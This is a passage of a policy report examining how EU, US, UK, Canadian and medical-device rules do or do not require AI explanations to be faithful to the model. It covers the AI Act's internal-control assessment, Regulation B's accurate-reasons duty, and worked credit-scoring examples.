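Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, Article 43 requires the provider to use a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Credit scoring falls under point 5.

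Internal control has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No one else has to rerun a test at any stage. The provider can choose the faithfulness metric, set the baseline, decide what counts as a pass and grade the result itself.

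Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, have a limited role in conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms in a recital that their work on Annex III currently concerns only biometric systems. Even a provider of biometric systems can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. The Commission can extend the role of notified bodies to the rest of Annex III, but until it does, lenders and credit bureaus will assess their own systems.

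Supervisors can intervene afterwards. The national financial regulator will normally supervise AI systems that a bank provides or uses in its lending. The 2026 amendment keeps this arrangement but gives the Commission's AI Office control over some other systems. The regulator can ask for the technical file, and a firm that replies to a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. This is probably the Act's strongest protection against metric shopping, but it depends on the regulator knowing what to ask for. If the regulator asked for every faithfulness test the firm ran, a single flattering score would be an incomplete answer, even if correct.

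### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment mostly changed the dates. The requirements for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the file required by Article 11 or the instructions required by Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

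Articles 43 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and neither article is in them. Article 43 has little effect yet, since the provider's duty to follow its procedure is in one of the postponed sections. Article 86 covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed. The exemption for older systems covers deployers as well as providers. Together, these provisions seem to leave a borrower who is refused a loan today with no usable right under Article 86.

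The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 or Annex IV. It changed Article 11 so that companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized can now also file the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission has to write that form, and how much space it gives to test methods will affect how much a supervisor can learn from a smaller lender or software firm. For product-based systems, the Commission can lift particular duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the law governing the product gives equivalent protection.

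Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but that description of the changes also fits the explanation duties, because providers have sixteen more months to meet a requirement that is no better defined than before.

### Standards that are still being written

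The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If EU law ever includes a faithfulness metric, it will most likely be in one of these standards. Delay to the standards was also one of the main reasons legislators postponed the Act.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards at the Commission's request. The part that matters most for explanations has been reorganised repeatedly. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, listed a separate Part 3 on transparency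 and human oversight. A Luxembourg data sheet from July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists transparency as Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight alone as Part 3 (prEN 18229-3), both still in development.

Part 3 has reached public comment. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on interpreting outputs and on interpretation tools. Its two sub-clauses, one on support for the people who oversee the system and one on their training material, take up about a page in total. No heading in the draft mentions faithfulness, or a metric, baseline or threshold for explanations. A test could still appear under a general heading, though a page leaves little room for a full faithfulness specification. The clause before this one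 does have a heading on testing, but the test is for automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on the system.

Part 2 will probably matter more, because it supports Article 13. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises Part 2's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. That breadth makes a precise test less likely. A typical approved customer can be a baseline for credit applicants but not for a system that reads X-rays, so a standard for every sector would have to leave the baseline open or include a method for choosing one.

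No title in the committee's wider programme, as shown on the Luxembourg list, refers to a way to measure explanations. The list includes European drafts on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems and on measures for managing bias, and an international project on measuring the performance of classification models. The closest document is ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification on explainability published in 2025. Its stated scope is to describe explanation methods and give guidance on which of them suit the aims of different stakeholders. The scope does not include a required metric, baseline or pass mark. The specification is also not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

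Outsiders have trouble seeing how the committee reaches its decisions. During an inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted the Commission's position that data protection and copyright prevented JTC 21 from sharing its minutes widely with the public. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Whether the committee chooses a faithfulness metric or decides against one, the public may not learn who argued for that outcome.

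### What the Court of Justice required

The GDPR is in force, while most of the AI Act's duties are on hold. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and the dispute over its answer went through the Austrian data protection authority and two courts. Among other questions, the Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the information had to be full enough for the customer to check that the decision really rested on what the agency had disclosed, which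 is in effect a question about faithfulness.

The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

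The words "actually applied" make this the clearest statement in EU law that an explanation must reflect how the system actually worked. A plausible explanation based on credit history would not satisfy the ruling if the model had relied on something else. The ruling also differs from the AI Act's internal control in who judges the explanation. If the agency and the customer disagree, an authority or a court can examine the withheld material and decide.

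The Court did not say how that authority should test an explanation. It did suggest explaining how changes in the data would have altered the outcome. Such an explanation is closest to a counterfactual, and it is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency because it concerns what would have altered the outcome rather than what was enough to produce it. But the Court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation, not as a requirement, and did not say which change to mention when several would have reversed the decision.

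A true counterfactual can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in the bank and is refused a loan. The bank tells her that she would have been approved with a balance of $14,000. She starts saving $5,000 a year and plans to reapply at 34, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that having more than $14,000 could only help. Both assumptions may be correct for a simple model, but either can fail for a complicated one, and she could not tell this from the explanation. The bank's statement was accurate for the exact case it described, so an authority that checked only that case would pass it.

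The ruling concerns only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although the Court had held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 will eventually also cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR and this ruling are likely to remain the main source of law for fully automated refusals.

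### An attempt to score methods against the articles

Researchers have begun to fill the gap with their own readings of the Act. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, conclude that all the provisions they studied (Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 and Annex IV) require at least faithfulness and robustness, which includes the stability of explanations. A legal expert among them coded each provision by the properties it requires of an explanation. On their reading, an Article 86 explanation must be short and stable, name only inputs that influenced the output and leave out only irrelevant ones, but it need not be complete. They read the Act as requiring a complete and detailed technical file, which need not be short.

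They then rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They say these properties lack general metrics that work for every method, so they asked ChatGPT for first estimates, reviewed them against the literature and settled disagreements by going back to the research together. They changed every score that ChatGPT proposed. Because ChatGPT's scores were only a first draft, the changes are weak evidence about how far human experts would disagree, but they do show how much the final table depends on the researchers' judgement.

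A formula turns the ratings into a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each method and article. It divides each rating by five, gives full weight to properties the law makes mandatory and less to optional or partial ones, and averages the results within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity). The three categories count equally in the final score. SHAP scores highest for every provision, with 0.80 for Article 86. Anchors, which explains an output with a short if-then rule, is second for that article with 0.68.

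Sovrano and colleagues checked whether the rankings would survive different legal weights. They moved the weights for mandatory, optional and partial properties up and down by as much as 0.2, and the order of the methods did not change. That check left the equal weighting of the three categories alone, and they note that others could weight the categories differently. Doubling the weight of the complexity category, which for Article 86 means brevity, is enough to put Anchors first:

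| Score for Article 86 | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Brevity | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Overall, brevity counted twice | 0.75 | 0.76 |

A lender that preferred Anchors could defend the second weighting by pointing out that Article 86 requires a clear explanation and that the Court of Justice required a concise one in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A lender that preferred SHAP could reply that a concise explanation is of little use if it misdescribes the model. The Act does not settle the argument because it assigns no weights.

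SHAP's rating of five out of five for faithfulness also depends on an unstated specification of faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues give this rating to exact SHAP values, noting that the approximations used in practice can be less faithful. They cite the mathematical rules that SHAP satisfies, including that its attributions add up to the output. But adding up exactly does not prove that attributions are faithful, and SHAP-style attributions can score well or badly on infidelity depending on which inputs the tester removes.

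Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods in their set. They published the ratings, weights and formula, so anyone can redo the calculation and see where the ranking changes. A provider using internal control could make the same kinds of choices while having a financial interest in the result, and would have to show them only to a supervisor who asked for the file.

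## What do the rules for banks and lenders require?

In the US, supervisors' nonbinding guidance on model risk encourages large banks to test their models and mentions interpretability as one thing they might measure. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, binds lenders and requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to be accurate. Neither includes a test of whether an explanation is true to the model, although Regulation B specifies what the reasons must accurately describe.

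### How a bank checks a model

Model risk is the potential for financial harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The main safeguard is validation, in which a bank evaluates whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are, usually before first use. The guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

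To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines how the developers designed and built the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and tests. For a credit model, the validator might ask why the developers trained it on data from a particular period or whether it makes sense for risk to fall as income rises. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted. Monitoring repeats such checks as customers and markets change.

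Explanations have no equivalent of outcomes analysis. A bank that predicts a 5% default rate will eventually learn the actual rate, but no later event will show whether a short credit history was the true reason for a refusal. The evidence for an explanation has to come from tests on the model itself, so later events are unlikely to expose a poorly chosen test as they would a bad forecast.

The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, under conceptual soundness. It suggests that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. This makes sense for a neural network, whose weights have no economic theory behind them to examine. But the guidance lets a bank measure a model's interpretability instead of examining its theory, and doesn't define "interpretability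 measures". A bank could take the term to mean a list of SHAP values, a faithfulness score, or a survey asking loan officers whether they understood the explanations.

Of the requirements, effective challenge could most easily expose metric shopping inside a bank. The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. A validator with all three could ask why the developers tested their explanations against one baseline, have them repeat the test with another, and delay approval until they did. The guidance also advises evaluating "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence", which gives the validator a reason to ask how many tests the developers ran. But it leaves each bank to decide how far its validators should take these checks.

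An explanation method might itself need validation. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, so it arguably fits this definition. A bank that accepted this reading would have to record the method's assumptions and limitations, including its baseline. If it bought the software, it might have to do so without seeing the code, because vendors often keep their methods secret.

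### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main US text on model risk for fifteen years. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the two agencies were responding to banks' growing use of models, driven partly by new capital rules. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* instead emphasises the 2008 financial crisis, when models that underestimated how closely losses would move together received too little independent challenge.

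The agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it under a covering letter, SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

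A footnote limits that promise. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that never tested its explanations would not face action from the agencies for that alone. But if it sent applicants inaccurate reasons as a result, it could be in breach of Regulation B, and the agencies could act on the breach.

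The label "guidance" may also matter less than it seems. The American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. The article also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI systems, but the new text gives a bank firmer grounds than before to refuse a particular test.

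The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance issues. The new guidance covers models in general and has no section on credit scoring.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers a neural network that predicts default. If a bank uses a language model to turn that network's attributions into a paragraph for call-centre staff, the guidance covers the attributions but not the paragraph, even though the staff may read only the paragraph. The agencies expect the bank's own risk management to determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

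The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". An OCC report repeated the promise and listed a lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it is not clear whether the agencies have issued it since.

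Meanwhile, the OCC, acting alone, published *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November, a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The title uses a recent executive order's term for AI and does not refer to machines that outperform people. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to the models covered by the April guidance.

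Explainability plays a small part in the OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among several factors a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk, such as reversibility and customer impact. The framework acknowledges that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but it leaves a bank's legal duties unchanged, so a bank that let a language model refuse loans would still owe applicants accurate reasons. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standard.

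### The UK and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own principles, SS1/23, since May 2024, aimed at banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Under SS1/23, a bank may consider interpretability and explainability, among other factors, when judging how complex a model is, and more complex models should get closer scrutiny. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, has adopted Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions of every size and expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model.

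CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. That is true of their scope, but they differ very little on faithfulness. British and Canadian banks, like American ones, can choose their own metric, baseline and pass mark.

### The duty to give accurate reasons

Regulation B applies to lenders of all sizes, including nonbanks. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to an existing account, must give the principal reasons. Congress created this duty in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Shanklin and colleagues studied the duty to see how far a legal setting narrows the choice of faithfulness tests.

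The official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a lender uses a credit-scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is a faithfulness requirement, although the regulation doesn't use the word. A lender that refused someone because of card utilisation could not cite a short credit history instead, even if that sounded more reasonable.

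The wording also rules out the conditional method of removing inputs. This method averages over an input's plausible values, and it can attribute part of a score to an input that the model never uses. If a model scored only income, for example, a notice might still cite the applicant's time at their current address because it predicts income. That reason would not relate to a factor actually scored. The interventional method avoids the problem by overwriting the input.

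The notice can be brief. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason may be given only as "length of credit history." From those words, the applicant can't tell whether a longer history would have led to approval, or how much the history mattered compared with the other reasons. An applicant can dispute an error in a credit file but has no practical way to check whether the lender chose the right reasons.

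### Two official ways to choose the reasons

The official interpretation does not prescribe a method for selecting principal reasons. It gives two examples, both suited to a scorecard. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

These methods can produce different notices. Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 95, and an applicant scores 60:

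| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 32 | 38 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 30 | 28 |
| Card utilisation | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Total | 60 | 97 | 107 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, this applicant's largest shortfalls are 15 points for inquiries and 12 for credit history. Compared with all applicants, the largest are 18 points for credit history and 16 for utilisation. A two-reason notice would therefore list credit history under either method, but the other reason would be inquiries under the first and utilisation under the second. Both notices would follow an official example and describe factors that the scorecard scored.

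Regulation B therefore allows some choice of reasons even when anyone can read the model. A neural network doesn't give each factor its own points, so the lender has to calculate them with something like the Wells Fargo procedure. The official examples don't explain how to do this.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms had to give applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders did. The bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance.

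In April 2026 the bureau also issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from the regulation. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule kept the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and did not change the notice requirements. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the law and the official interpretation still require lenders to give accurate reasons. The circulars only explained how that duty applied to complex models, so a lender cannot use their withdrawal to justify inaccurate reasons.

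The amendment arguably makes faithful notices more important. Congress intended the duty to give reasons to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders who have to explain a refusal are less likely to base it on a forbidden ground. The duty works mainly against disparate treatment, the form of discrimination that Regulation B still bans. It fails if a lender can refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocent reason that passes a convenient test.

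A second purpose of notices is to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their record or correct a mistake in it. The two purposes can require a notice to give different reasons. It must reveal what the decision was based on to expose discrimination, but to help the applicant it should identify the factor that would make the most difference if it changed.

### Which applicant should be the reference?

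Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that divides the gap between a refused applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

If the model is a scorecard, the procedure matches the official examples. A scorecard has no interactions between factors, so each factor's share is the reference applicant's points for that factor minus the refused applicant's. A reference applicant with 32, 30 and 35 points would give the same reasons as the comparison with people who only just passed. The choice of reference applicant therefore determines whether the procedure follows one of the two official methods or neither.

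Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval line suits this setting. A notice explains why a lender refused someone it might have approved, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. The official example, which uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, supports this, as does the aim of showing applicants where they fell short.

In their illustration, Nair and colleagues used a much stronger reference, with every input at the 75th percentile. The gap between this reference and the refused applicant was about 3.24 in log-odds, but only 0.22 of that (7%) lay between the refused applicant and the approval line. The rest separated a borderline applicant from an excellent one. If borderline applicants also tend to have short credit histories, comparing the refused applicant with one of them would reduce the share attributed to credit history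 and might rank inquiries first.

The procedure would allow a closer reference. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the point on the approval line nearest to the refused applicant. The law supports a reference near the approval line, but Regulation B does not require one, and the argument by Shanklin and colleagues carries less weight than a legal rule. The other official example uses the average of all applicants, which could be well above the line at a lender that approves most people, as it is in the scorecard above. A lender that prefers the 75th percentile would have more to justify, because that profile matches neither example.

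### Who gets the blame for a joint effect?

Some factors raise the risk of default only in combination, and the law gives even less guidance on these. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency, meaning missed payments, adds 3 on its own, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The refused applicant has all four problems and the reference applicant has none, so the gap to divide among the four factors is 9.5.

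The Wells Fargo procedure switches in the refused applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect. Switching in credit history or utilisation changes nothing until the other has been switched in, and then it adds the full 4. Each comes after the other in half of the orders, so each averages 2. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries.

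But lowering utilisation or lengthening the credit history alone would reduce the log-odds by 4, because the joint effect would disappear. Either change would help more than fixing delinquency or inquiries, yet the notice mentions neither utilisation nor the length of the credit history. If the applicant missed approval by 3.5, paying down the cards would be enough to qualify, while clearing up the missed payments or the inquiries alone would not. If the utilisation figure in the credit file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

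There is still a good argument for sharing the joint effect between credit history and utilisation. If each factor received the full amount that correcting it alone would save, the joint effect would count twice, and the four amounts would add up to 13.5 although the whole gap is only 9.5. Sharing the effect avoids this and treats the two factors equally, which is fair if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap.

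Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would reduce the penalty would not always work either. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if either credit history or utilisation was bad, instead of only when both were. If both were bad, correcting just one would not reduce the penalty, so both would score zero and the notice would omit the largest penalty. The Wells Fargo procedure would still give each of them 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the purpose of helping applicants counts against the procedure's ranking but does not supply a rule to replace it.

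A lender could instead choose the pair that would lower the log-odds most if the applicant corrected both. In the original example, that pair is delinquency with either utilisation or credit history, which would lower the log-odds by 7. But the lender would have to choose between utilisation and credit history, which are equally responsible, and leaving one out is hard to reconcile with the ban on omitting a principal reason. The rule would also miss the penalty that applies when either utilisation or credit history is bad, because correcting those two would lower the log-odds by only 4, while correcting delinquency and inquiries would lower them by 5.5. A notice with four reasons would solve both problems here, but a real model usually has more factors than a notice has room for.

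Shanklin and colleagues also show that the procedure has a faithfulness metric built into it, because selecting the factors with the largest shares always produces the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. In this version, the tester switches a random group of factors to the reference applicant's values, then records how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the notice's reasons were in the group. The score is the correlation between these two measurements over many groups, with very small and very large groups counting for more than mid-sized ones.

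A lender that used this metric to check notices from the Wells Fargo procedure would always find that no other notice of the same length scored higher. Other published metrics can disagree. In the example, the possible two-reason notices score as follows, with removed factors set to the reference applicant's values:

| Reasons in the notice | Built-in metric (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
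|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0.69 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency and utilisation, or delinquency and credit history | 0.60 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries and utilisation, or inquiries and credit history | 0.51 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 0.43 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The Wells Fargo notice ranks first of the six on sufficiency and fifth on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because correcting one of the interacting factors removes their whole joint effect, and keeping only one produces none of it.

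Regulation B does not settle which result matters. It requires lenders to give the principal reasons but not their sizes, so it does not need to specify how to divide a joint effect. The lender can also change the result by grouping the factors differently. If it treated credit history and utilisation as a single factor, that factor would get the full 4 and rank first, but the lender would then need one accurate reason that covered both.

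A bank's validator could object that the notice omits the change that would help the applicant most, and the developers could reply that the notice has the best available sufficiency score. SR 26-2 would allow the bank to accept either argument. An applicant who sued could argue that high utilisation was a principal reason and that the notice unlawfully omitted it, but the court would first have to decide what makes a reason "principal" when two factors hurt the applicant only in combination.

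## What does medical device guidance require?

Medical device regulators ask developers for detailed evidence of how often a system's diagnoses are right, but they set no test for whether its explanations accurately reflect how the model works. US regulators mostly recommend explanations without requiring them. The EU's AI Act will require most medical AI to produce interpretable outputs, and an outside assessor will check compliance.

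### Explanations that users can understand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued joint principles on transparency in June 2024. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) defines "logic" as information about how a model reached an output, and explainability as the degree to which someone can explain that logic "in a way that a person can understand". This definition covers whether a person can understand the explanation, but not whether the explanation is true.

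The three regulators consider it valuable to share a device's logic "when this information is available and easily understood". Under this condition, a developer could leave out an accurate explanation because it is complicated, or give a simple one that misdescribes the model. The regulators also say that access to the logic helps people assess a device critically, which is true only if the explanation is faithful. They suggest involving users in design to help validate transparency, but name no metric, comparison or pass mark for explanations. The principles are only "considerations", so developers are not required to follow them.

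The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has drawn up its own principles for machine learning in devices. RAPS's *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles* notes that they include giving users clear, essential information but omit the transparency additions of 2024.

The FDA went into more detail in draft guidance published in January 2025. The 67-page draft covers managing a device throughout its life, including its user interface, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In it, the FDA recommends that developers validate explanation displays for their intended users, because a poorly designed display could mislead users. This is an advance on the joint principles, but the draft leaves developers to choose the test. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than the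 A-list.

### When an explanation keeps software out of regulation

In US law, an explanation can also help decide whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion, and its current version dates from 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

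- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as laboratory results or a radiologist's report.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

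To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and report the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant patient information, including which data are missing. Almost all of these disclosures are about the product in general.

One of the FDA's examples comes closer to requiring faithfulness. A program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which information the program considers, the data are described in too little detail for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients, and the doctor cannot see "the key variables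 that influenced the recommendations".

A list of variables that did not influence the recommendation would fail this description, even if it looked sensible. But the FDA does not say how to identify the key variables or check the list. The only test it mentions for independent review is usability testing, which developers may need "in some cases". Usability testing could show whether doctors understand a list naming breast density and family history, but not whether the program had relied on something else, such as which clinic the patient attended.

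The criterion works better for software that applies published rules. In another FDA example, a program matches a patient with kidney failure to the treatment criteria in a clinical guideline and shows how she meets them. Her doctor can check the match against the guideline. A trained model has no such document to check against, so the doctor has to trust the list of key variables.

This gives developers an unusual incentive, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation could help a product avoid the review most likely to reveal that the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the developer of the mammogram program makes the missing disclosures and adds a list of SHAP values for each patient. It could then argue that the program is no longer a device, in which case the FDA would not review the program or the list before sale. The FDA might disagree, however, and treat the program as an unauthorised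 device. The developer would also struggle to claim that it intended the list for independent review if it knew the list was false, but it would have a more respectable defence if it had tried several faithfulness metrics and kept the best score.

Some software is regulated as a device however good its explanation. An alarm for sepsis is one example, because the FDA considers that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that the agency has still not defined "time-critical". Software that analyses X-rays is also always a device, because it fails the criterion on images.

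### How EU device law and the AI Act combine

EU developers of medical AI will have to satisfy two laws. In June 2025, the EU's AI Board and Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national regulators, published a joint document explaining how the two laws fit together. The document, MDCG (2025), is not legally binding, but it is the main official guide to the overlap.

Medical AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires a notified body (an outside assessor) to check it. This covers devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III, but not the simplest Class I devices or those a hospital makes for its own use. The developer of X-ray software therefore has to satisfy an outside assessor, unlike a lender using internal control. The developer can put the evidence for both laws into a single technical file.

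For Class IIa and IIb devices, however, the notified body examines the technical files of only a representative sample. A company with several imaging products in the same category could therefore sell one whose heat maps no outsider had checked in detail.

According to MDCG, manufacturers must ensure that deployers can "understand the logic, limitations, and behaviour" of a device's AI components. Like the AI Act's wording, this implies faithfulness. But the same passage also calls for interpretation tools and interfaces that make outputs "meaningful and trustworthy", and a plausible explanation could appear to do that as well as a faithful one. The document covers usability engineering, which means designing a device so that people make fewer mistakes with it, but it names no metric for explanations.

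MDCG notes that the AI Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", partly to ensure that the systems comply with the Act. Interpretability is one of the Act's requirements, so a strict notified body could ask for a faithfulness metric and a pass mark that the developer had fixed before testing. The same duty applies to credit scoring, but there the provider would interpret it rather than a notified body.

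The developer would still choose the metric. It can test at any time during development, so it could try six metrics early and "define" the one that scored best before the test that goes into the file. MDCG discusses the duty under performance evaluation, where it also says the laws allow flexibility in choosing validation methods. A developer could cite that passage to argue that the metrics need only cover diagnoses.

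In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical device law to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then have applied to devices only where the Commission expressly extended them. Parliament and the Council rejected the move in their deal of 7 May 2026, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz reported. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) said this was not the outcome it sought, as it had wanted developers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that the final text keeps devices under both laws.

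### What a developer must show about a diagnosis

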